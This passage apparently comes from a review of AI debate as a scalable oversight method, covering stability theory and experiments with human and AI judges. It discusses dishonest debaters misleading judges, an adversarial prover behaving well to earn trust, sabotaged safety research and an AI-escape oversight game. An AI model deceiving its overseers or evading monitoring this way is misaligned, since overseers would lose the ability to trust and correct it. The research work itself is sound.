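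The computation Bob needs limits how useful this is. It grows with 2²ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split, so with ten subclaims that factor alone is about a million. The proof also shows only that Bob exists, not how to find him. It constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, which would take exponential computing time to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob for several steps for each step of Alice's training. Experiments would have to test whether ordinary training then finds a good enough Bob, and a safety case based on debate would need those results.

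### Stability

An honest Alice can have trouble too. Suppose all 100 of her subclaims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob falsely says that there is a 90% chance that exactly one is false, and that he can't tell which. He gives the main claim a 10% chance of being true and each subclaim 99.1%, so his estimates are consistent. Alice picks a subclaim and says Bob's estimate for it is too low, and a person confirms that the subclaim is true. She gains only 0.009, although Bob's estimate of the main claim was wrong by 90 percentage points.

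The protocol therefore needs arguments in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. Let pᵢ be the correct probability of subclaim i and p̂ᵢ Bob's estimate, and let P and P̂ be the resulting probabilities of the main claim. In the version that their appendix uses, an argument is ρ-stable if

|p̂ᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε for every i implies |P̂ − P| ≤ ρε.

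For the argument that needs all 100 subclaims to be true, ρ is 100. If the argument fails only when at least 50 of the 100 subclaims are false, ρ is 2. Bob would then have to be wrong by at least 45 percentage points about some subclaim to bring his probability estimate for the main claim down to 10%, and Alice could get him penalized for that error.

If Alice is honest, her argument is stable at every level, and she knows the right answer to every subclaim, then with d rounds of splitting she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. If she answers only 90% of questions correctly, some strategy for Bob can limit her to about 90% of that. Honesty therefore earns her more, but perhaps only slightly. With ρ = 2 and nine rounds, the full reward is 1/1,024, so lying on a tenth of the questions lowers her reward by about 0.0001 per debate. Training would need a lot of debates to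 detect such a small difference. By comparison, nine rounds with ten subclaims each cover a billion elementary steps, so a random path through them would find a single flaw only once in a billion debates.

Stability matters only for the honest Alice's reward. The limit on a lying Alice's reward holds without it, so an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make lying worthwhile. Many good arguments are unstable, however. In an ordinary mathematical proof every step has to hold, so ρ is as large as the number of steps. The original problem of telling such an argument from an obfuscated one remains, and the protocol gives little reward for either.

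The guarantee also applies to averages over many questions. It gives Alice a reason to learn to answer correctly, but her score in a single debate is weak evidence that her answer was correct. The guarantee is therefore more useful for training than for an official who has one decision to make.

### Evidence that shares a mistake

Supporting each point with several pieces of evidence and going with the majority can make an argument more stable. If each piece is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 0.03%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that with enough independent evidence for every human judgment, this construction produces a stable argument. It also meets a stricter condition with ρ = ½, under which errors at least halve from one level to the next. They warn that the protocol can't check whether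 the evidence is independent.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 post by an independent researcher, works out what happens when errors in the evidence are correlated. Suppose all the evidence relies on the same assumption, which is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is then also wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces there are. Checking pieces one at a time doesn't reveal the correlation, because each still has the expected error rate.

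Even a weak correlation limits what more evidence can add. If the errors of any two pieces have correlation r, then n pieces have the same variance as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.01, ten thousand pieces are worth about 99, and no amount of evidence is worth more than 100.

The calculation is right, but that last figure understates how large the problem can be. A majority of 100 truly independent pieces of evidence, each wrong 10% of the time, would practically never be wrong. With a correlation of 0.01, the post's bound allows the majority to be wrong up to about 0.56% of the time, however much evidence there is, though this is still much better than 10%.

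As the post acknowledges, none of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes independence. The harm from a shared mistake depends on how reliable each piece is. The theorem requires an error rate of at most ε/4n per piece, where n is the length of the question. With ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, that is one in 40,000, and a shared mistake that rare would seldom make any particular vote wrong. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that pieces that are right only two-thirds of the time would also work if there were more of them. A shared mistake could then make a third of the votes wrong.

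The majority vote also changes which of the protocol's guarantees are at risk. It replaces the original question with one about what most of the evidence supports. Alice can answer the new question honestly and still be wrong about the original one if the pieces of evidence share a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that once debaters use the vote, safety as well as usefulness depends on the evidence being independent.

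The appendix's version of stability partly answers the objection because it allows any correlation among Bob's errors. Under it, a majority vote over eleven pieces of evidence has ρ = 11/6, so if Bob is off by 10 percentage points on each piece, he can be off by 18 on the result. Voting no longer reduces errors, but arguments with a low ρ are still safe from correlated errors in Bob's estimates. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes the human judge makes about many pieces of evidence at once, because it treats the judge's verdicts as the truth.

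The post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates with the same prover, and refusing to rely on a vote when the possible error is too high. An adversary could defeat this by behaving well until it has a good record. Without such an estimate, the judge has to find out whether the evidence is independent, and may have only the debaters to ask.

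## Do human judges become more accurate?

The first experiments found that debate did not make human judges more accurate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues used stories that take about half an hour to read, which judges could skim within a time limit. Some judges also read one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and they did no better than judges who read no arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reported a second experiment in which each side could also reply to the other, but this did not make judges more accurate either.

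Debate had little chance to help judges in either experiment, because a judge who can skim the story needs the debaters less, and two turns leave little room to pursue a doubtful claim.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues used the same kind of story in 2023 but hid it from the judges. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Nearly all the judges had started close to 50%, so both formats helped a lot. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were faulty or arguable.

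The ten-point advantage over consultancy is less certain. Its p-value is 0.04, so if the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. The researchers compared several formats without correcting for the number of comparisons. They added consultancy only in June, four months after the first debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

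Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge never extracted the key evidence, which an opponent would have had good reason to quote. Mistakes in debates looked easier to fix. In 46% of them the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could rebut the other. The two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates, but both were on the research team, so it isn't clear how many ordinary judges could match them.

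Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Their average score under the logarithmic rule was −0.89, while a judge who reported 50% straight away and stopped would have scored −1. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% would score −0.63 before the deduction for extra rounds. That deduction explains only about 0.1 of the difference, and most of the rest comes from misplaced confidence. Consultancy judges averaged −1.24, so they would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start and stopping.

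Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters did. It was also unpersuasive when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right more often in those consultancies (87%) than in the ones where it argued for the right answer (74%).

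Khan and colleagues got much better results from AI debaters in 2024, again with hidden stories. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after debates, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. They also became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters to be more persuasive. That is encouraging, because more persuasive debaters might have misled the judges more. But the debaters could support their arguments with verified quotations, and the judges had no other access to the story.

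### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose subjects on which many people have strong feelings, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, they recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs to assess factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges talked either to two AI advisers arguing opposite sides or to a single adviser.

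Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the two subjects, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. On COVID-19, judges were right about 70% of the time after debates. Fewer of them switched from a correct belief to a wrong one than with consultancy.

Debate's advantage over a single adviser on COVID-19 claims was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics. The two groups were about equally accurate after debates, but the mainstream judges gained more because they had done somewhat worse than the sceptics with a single adviser. The difference in gains could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.13), so the results don't really support the conclusion that sceptics are harder to persuade.

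Adding an opponent seems to have changed what judges read. Debaters relied heavily on conflicting evidence for about two-thirds of the claims, while consultants did so for about half. Emotional appeals were rare in both formats. Because each person judged several claims, something they learned in one session could have affected the next.

### Scientific claims with nothing to quote

Carro and colleagues avoided that problem in 2026 by showing each person a single debate. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including controlled nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that someone has or has not built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate about the specific statements,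 they chose again.

Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in late 2025. Each wrote three turns of at most 100 words. In one debate, the honest side said that the United States restricted an existing market when it banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and mentioned Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," because it had to maintain that such aircraft never worked reliably.

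The task was harder than the story debates in that neither side had a document to quote, so judges had to weigh one unsupported assertion against another. It was also easier in one way, because the rules made the dishonest debater defend a sweeping falsehood throughout, to stop the two sides from drifting towards the same position. An AI trying to mislead people could pick a much less conspicuous claim.

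The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after exclusions, mostly for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly. Ninety-two of them answered a specific question, read a debate, and answered the question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

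The starting figure was below 50% because about half of the debate group held the mistaken general belief, and the researchers had written false statements to match it. Only 20% of the people with that belief initially chose the right specific statement. In the consultancy group, 60% held the correct general belief, which helps explain why its starting figure was higher.

A group that starts at 41% would rise to 50% if everyone simply guessed again, so part of the gain might be an illusion. But the published percentages also show how many people changed their minds, and in which direction:

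| Format | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

After a debate, people who had been wrong were over three times as likely to switch answers as people who had been right, which random guessing would not produce. The consultant changed more minds than the debaters did, but was about as likely to persuade people to abandon a correct answer as to adopt one.

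Debate also corrected both kinds of judge at about the same rate. Among judges who started with the wrong specific answer, it corrected 13 of the 36 who held the mistaken general belief and 6 of the 18 who held the correct one. Accuracy rose more in the first group (from 20% to 44%, compared with 62% to 70% in the second) mainly because more of its members started out wrong.

### How large is the effect?

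An accuracy of 57.6% is not very good. With 92 judges, coin tosses would land at least that far from 50% about one time in six. However, two other groups in the study also read debates and answered again before discussing them. Carro and colleagues report smaller gains for these groups, of 11.0 and 3.8 percentage points, neither significant alone. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48%) were right before the debate and 190 (59%) were right afterwards. Fifty-eight people corrected a mistake and 25 abandoned a right answer. Chance would very rarely produce such a split, so the effect is probably real, but ten points is a better estimate of its size than the first group's sixteen.

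The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. Carro and colleagues compared judges' accuracy in each format with their starting accuracy, but did not report a direct test between the formats with human judges, so the comparisons here are rough calculations from their figures. Final accuracy was nine points higher in the main debate group than after consultancy, a difference that chance would produce about 25% of the time. The change in accuracy differed by 19 points, which chance would produce about 3% of the time, before any correction for multiple tests. With all three debate groups included, the changes differed by 13 points, which chance would produce about 10% of the time. The study had 80 consultancy judges, too few to establish whether debate improves accuracy more.

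People who began with the mistaken general belief remained below 50% accuracy after the debate in all three groups. If most judges share a misconception, and 44% of them vote for the truth after a debate, the false answer still earns more reward in training than the true one.

The classification of people as mistaken isn't perfect. For example, one of the general statements labeled true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but a participant thinking of a working heart or kidney could reasonably disagree. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, taking facts from sources such as NASA, and no specialists checked the statements.

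### Does the correction carry over?

If a debate helps someone understand a topic better, it should also help them answer related questions. To test this, the researchers asked 89 people about a different claim after the debate. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

These people scored 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Their final accuracy was almost the same as the main debate group's, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over. The result doesn't establish this, because that accuracy was not significantly above chance and the plausible range for the difference between the two groups ran from 15 points worse to 13 points better. The two questions may also have differed in difficulty.

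### Confidence, votes and discussion

Judges' confidence after a debate was a useful but limited guide to whether they were right. Among people who had read debates, accuracy was 61% across all verdicts and 75% across the 28% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85. Judges who were unsure before the debate seemed to gain slightly more from it, but this difference could be due to chance.

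Judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, even though their accuracy fell slightly. In the main debate group, confidence rose only from 58 to 68. Choosing between the two formats by how confident judges felt would therefore lead to the wrong choice, consultancy.

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one by grouping 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 panels of three, with everyone on a panel having read the same debate. The panels' majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028).

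Most of this follows from arithmetic. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.586, the accuracy of all 324 debate judges, this gives 62.8%, almost exactly what the panels achieved. Voting raises accuracy when judges are right more than half the time and lowers it when they are right less often. Panels in which most members held the mistaken general belief were right only 42% of the time after the debate, or 44% when votes were weighted by confidence. Overall, weighting led to the correct answer in only two more of the 72 panels.

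Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy. In one group, judges talked in online chat rooms of two to four people for three to ten minutes after the debate, with a researcher encouraging everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it, and 62.2% after the discussion. Their average confidence still rose by another five points after the discussion.

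In another group, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, without knowing what they were talking to. Accuracy went from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, but none of these changes was significant. For a team that wants several opinions, collecting independent votes looks cheaper and better than holding a meeting.

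### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight AI models. The last three in this table are small models that anyone can download. Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
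| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

The paper's title contrasts people with weaker AI models, which fairly describes how their accuracy changed. But the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little room to improve, and all of them were still far more accurate than the people after the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell six points to 79%, while the human judges rose ten points to 59%. A developer who only wanted correct verdicts on these questions would choose the model. However, a model that debate tends to make less accurate would be a poor supervisor on questions it can't already answer.

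The small models had a more basic problem. They favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the honest side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Swapping the order and averaging the results keeps this bias from favouring either side, but does not make the models good judges.

To make the comparison with people closer, the researchers also told models to hold a correct or a mistaken general belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the correct belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the mistaken one. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more strongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro partly recovered from the mistaken belief, with its accuracy rising from 4% to 20%.

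This result is hard to interpret because the instructions told each model to answer from its assigned perspective throughout, but also allowed it to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that stayed wrong may have been following the instruction to keep its perspective. A person who sincerely doubts that fusion is possible is not following such an instruction. The results without assigned beliefs are therefore better evidence about how AI judges respond to debate.

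Most of the AI panels did use assigned beliefs, so the same doubt applies to them. Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly improve accuracy, and neither did increasing the panel to seven. Making the three copies agree on an answer reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. The drop came from panels in which most judges had started with the correct belief, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

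When judges were not required to agree, those in the minority often gave way to the majority. In panels of three copies, minority judges with the correct belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while minority judges with the mistaken belief adopted it 18% of the time. The difference could be chance, but if the truth were easier to defend, one would expect judges with the correct belief to give way less often.

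Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, and minority judges who were wrong became more likely to change their answers than those who were right. These judges were also given different demographic descriptions, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the descriptions explains the better results.

### When do people gain?

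Judges' accuracy improved most when the debaters could quote from a story that the judges couldn't read, rising from about 50% or 60% to well over 80%. When the debaters could offer only assertions, as in Carro and colleagues' study, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points. It didn't improve when judges could skim the story themselves and the debate was very short.

Verified evidence is probably the main reason judges became more accurate, but the studies can't prove this because they differ in too many ways. Between 2022 and 2023, the New York University researchers also hid the story from judges, lengthened the debates and let judges ask questions, and any of these changes might have mattered most. Nobody has run the obvious experiment, in which the same people judge the same questions with and without verified quotations.

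The findings on consultancy are somewhat more consistent. In 2023, human consultants misled judges more successfully than GPT-4 did, and Michael and colleagues predicted that consultancy would get worse as AI became more skilled at arguing. By 2026, people who questioned a Claude Opus 4.5 consultant were about as accurate as chance and much more confident. The tasks were different, so this result only weakly confirms the prediction.

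A judge could have answered the questions in all of these experiments with the right document and some time. Carro and colleagues say their questions were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar, and that they required no long chains of reasoning. People will need the most help when the reasoning is too hard for them to follow. The physics debates at OpenAI came closer to that situation, and the judges were unreliable.

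## When does debate help an AI judge?

Nearly all early experiments with AI judges used the same reading task. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models judged, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, the debaters and the judge saw the same material.

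Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every task. But debate reliably improved on their unaided accuracy only when an article was hidden from them, and even then it did not help Gemma 7B. Judges were most accurate when they could read the article themselves. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

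Even when the article is hidden from the judge, the arguments may contribute little to the gains from debate. Kenton and colleagues point out that judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments did better with the verified quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments.

They also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer, drawn from two tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use it. The other twelve were questions about common misconceptions, and half of those mistakes came from ambiguous questions.

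### A critic that is free to agree

In most of these experiments, one debater had to defend an answer it might have rejected. Elasky and colleagues dropped that rule in their May 2026 experiments. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model acts as critic and says whether it agrees. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. For comparison, they used open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

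The judge saw the whole problem and the whole solution, so there was no information gap. One set of tasks was 976 competitive programming problems, and the researchers marked the solutions by running hidden tests. The other was ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and then must produce the exact grid for a new case.

Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge who accepted everything would look quite accurate. To avoid rewarding this, Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1. The table shows how this score works for one pairing, with Qwen3.5-122B as debater and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B as judge. The counts are the published error rates scaled to 1,000 programs.

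| Judge's verdict | Program right (737) | Program wrong (263) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts after consultancy | 702 | 160 |
| Rejects after consultancy | 35 | 103 |
| Accepts after debate | 703 | 87 |
| Rejects after debate | 34 | 176 |

Each type of verdict, accepting or rejecting, gets its own F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct verdicts of that type / (2 × correct verdicts of that type + all wrong verdicts)

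After consultancy, the judge gives 195 wrong verdicts. Its F1 score is 1,404/1,599 = 0.88 for accepting programs and 206/401 = 0.51 for rejecting them. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, about 0.70. After debate, the F1 scores are 0.92 and 0.74, so macro-F1 is 0.83. A judge that accepted every program would be right 74% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of 0.42, because its F1 score for rejecting would be zero.

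The judge's macro-F1 rose by about 14 points, but its accuracy rose by only 7.4 points, from 80.5% to 87.9%.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two:

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy | Critic's lead over the judge alone | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +12 | 100% → 100% |
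| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +16 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +19 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −6 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +1 | 67% → 53% |

The gains and leads are in points of macro-F1, and the leads are derived from the published error rates. The "judge alone" sees the problem and the solution but no arguments. The last column covers only correct verdicts.

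### A better critic, and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions are both met. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than trust them.

Debate can fail even when the debaters are better at checking solutions than at writing them. The debaters had this advantage in all five pairings, but debate failed in two. In those two, the critic could tell the judge little or nothing that the judge couldn't already work out. The paper describes the gpt-oss critic's lead as slightly negative, but the published error rates put the critic six points behind the judge, so a judge that copied it would have done worse than one working alone.

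A follow-up experiment supports the condition about the critic. Elasky and colleagues gave the transcripts from the first Qwen pairing to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B itself. It scored much higher than the smaller judge after consultancy but about the same after debate, so debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

The judge's instructions also affected the results. Originally, they told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to trace through an example itself. In one debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them, claiming there was a bug that a line of the code prevents. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the smaller judge's consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 and debate's gain halved to 7.3 points. They treat this smaller gain as the more robust estimate. With gpt-oss, however,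 the simpler instructions lowered scores in every format.

One of the code debates shows what checking involves. The program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number s. It rejected values of s below n, but it should have rejected any value below 2n − 1, the smallest possible total. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples supplied with the problem, found that they worked, and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

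In the other debate, the judge was gpt-oss-20B. The program printed 4 instead of 1 for n = 0, and the critic objected to that case. The judge replied that the program handled n = 0 separately, though it contained no code to do so, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Checking matters because critics make false objections. About 15% of the Qwen3.5-122B critic's objections were to programs that worked, as were about a third of the smaller Qwen3.5-35B critic's. On the puzzles, the share of false objections was 3% for Gemini and 8% for Claude. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a wrong account of what a program does can easily sound plausible to a judge that isn't running it, whereas a judge can test a wrong puzzle rule against several examples.

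The evidence that checking explains the results is weaker than the evidence about the critic. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and the three successful pairings also used the most capable models. The judges in those three pairings were already checking nearly everything before a critic joined in. The critic seems to have given them something better to check, without making them more careful. A Claude model also produced the checking rates as a reviewer, including the perfect scores for Claude Opus 4.5, and no human had tested that reviewer's reliability.

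In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within about three points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could drop the judge and get nearly the same result from the critic's verdict. The judge is there in case the critic can't be trusted, and these experiments hardly tested that. The instructions for the code debates describe a collaborative review in which the proposer and critic can both win. This gave the critic no reason to mislead anyone, and when the critic is honest, a judge that accepts everything it says does about as well as one that checks.

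### Fewer wrong answers accepted, with or without rebuttals

Debate improved on consultancy mostly by leading the judge to reject more wrong programs. In the first Qwen pairing, the judge accepted 61% of wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate, and it rejected about 5% of right ones either way. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training, but a reward that still goes to a third of wrong programs is far from safe.

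Consultancy, in which the judge hears only the proposer's defence, had a more mixed effect. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged puzzle solutions alone, it wrongly rejected a right answer in 21.0% of all cases and wrongly accepted a wrong one in 16.0%. Hearing the defence cut wrong rejections to 2.5% but raised wrong acceptances to 27.7%. Adding a critic cut wrong rejections further, to 0.8%, and reversed most of the increase in wrong acceptances, bringing them down to 18.5%.

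Elasky and colleagues also removed everything after the critic's opening message. In the three successful pairings, this made no measurable difference to macro-F1, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. They estimated that judging a puzzle solution with the Claude models cost $1.55 with a full debate and $0.76 with only the critic's opening. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

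Rebuttals changed the verdict of the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, from reject to accept in 104 cases and from accept to reject in 28, but they did not make it significantly more accurate overall.

These results fit poorly with the theory, in which much of debate's benefit comes from the exchange of replies. But in theory, extra rounds help by breaking up problems that are too large to check all at once. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who also found that the number of turns had no effect, suggest that their questions may have been too simple to show one. A competitive programming solution is short enough for one good objection to settle whether it is correct. Rebuttals might also help a model more if it had trained on them, which none of these experiments tested.

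Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also ran two independent consultants on both Qwen pairings to test whether debate won only because it used more computing power. The second consultant made no significant difference in one pairing and made the judge worse in the other.

### When the answer key is wrong

Code and puzzles are convenient because a computer can mark the answers, but the marking can still mislead. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that debate seemed to make judges accept far more wrong programs. They traced this to faults in the tasks. An audit, done mostly by AI models, flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

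One task asked for a series whose length matched the number of days in a date range, counting both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, that suggests ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge agreed with them, and all three were marked wrong.

Mathematics has a different problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that models in trial debates often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. If only the final answer is graded, a critic who rejects a solution because of a nonsensical step will be marked wrong, so they plan to grade individual steps instead.

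*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on a task closer to real supervision, spotting deliberately sabotaged AI safety research. It found little to no benefit from debate over a lone AI judge.

### Widening the gap

The debaters in these experiments were only somewhat more capable than the judges. On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-122B could solve 74% by itself and Qwen3.5-35B 65%. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to estimate what happens as the gap widens.

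They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn differences in skill into chances of winning. A player rated D points below an opponent has a chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points below its opponent has a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%. "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Models then played four oversight games, including debate, and the paper fitted lines relating general ability to skill at each game. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges. More capable debaters were no harder to judge, presumably because both sides had improved.

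Engels and colleagues used these lines to estimate how often a chain of supervision would succeed. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, and every step has to succeed. If each of three steps works 80% of the time, the whole chain works 51% of the time. For debate, the estimated success rate was 51.7% with a gap of 400 points between the first supervisor and the final model and the best number of steps. Under the same conditions, it was between 9% and 14% for the other games, which included spotting hidden flaws in code and stopping an AI from escaping in a role-play. The rates generally fell as the gap grew.

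Debate looks much better than the other three games mostly because of how the games work. A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins, so Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing. That figure is also an extrapolation, since the researchers only ran single steps. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly measure what people like rather than what models can do.

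This is consistent with the finding that debate helps most when the critic is well ahead of the judge. Elasky and colleagues measured how much debate adds compared with consultancy, while Engels and colleagues measured how often supervision succeeds. A weaker judge has more to gain from help but can still be wrong more often.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a score that measures how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth rather than a falsehood. The score can also show when advice does harm. If a judge with no help gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, an AI whose reward is the logarithm of the judge's belief in its answer earns log 0.7 for the truth and log 0.3 for the falsehood, a difference of 0.85. If a consultant can raise the judge's belief in the truth to 0.9 by arguing for it, or in the falsehood to 0.75 by arguing for that instead,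 the difference drops to log 0.9 − log 0.75, or 0.18, so the consultant has less reason to be honest than if the judge had ignored it.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured how strongly different oversight methods reward honesty, using 100 school mathematics questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate gave the largest reward. Consultancy gave a smaller reward than either leaving the judge alone or showing it a single one-sided argument, so letting this judge ask questions apparently made it easier to mislead. The reward for honesty increased with more persuasive debaters but not with more persuasive consultants.

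The ranking is tentative because it comes from only one judge model and 100 questions. The liars were models instructed to lie, and the wrong solutions in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were ordinary mistakes. An AI that wanted to deceive its judge could choose errors that are hard to find, and neither study shows how well debate would work against such errors.

### From AI judges to people

Some of these findings should hold whoever the judge is. The critic's first message is the same whether a model or a person reads it, so about 15% of the objections a human reviewer got from the Qwen3.5-122B critic would also be false. Researchers could measure the critic's advantage over people directly by having people assess a sample of solutions without help. Elasky and colleagues recommend this kind of audit before using debate on a new type of task, then checking whether the judge verifies the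 critic's claims.

AI judges are a poor guide to how much people would check. A person with a computer could have settled the dispute about n = 0 in seconds by running the program. But Qwen3.5-35B did its own checking for nearly every correct verdict, and a reviewer with hundreds of programs to get through probably wouldn't. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight itself but judged 92% of solutions correctly after a debate. That is encouraging for supervising work one can't do, but it depended on comparing grids cell by cell, which few people have the patience to do.

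Results for AI judges also become outdated quickly. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason before giving a verdict either did not affect their accuracy or reduced it. Two years later, the judges that benefited from debate were those that reasoned through the objections themselves.

A key uncertainty, according to Kenton and colleagues, is whether people will be able to follow and accurately judge the arguments of superhuman AI. Testing weak models against slightly stronger ones gives little evidence about this. Experiments could at least measure how well people resist a bad critic, by mixing false objections with true ones and counting how many of each people accept.

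## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

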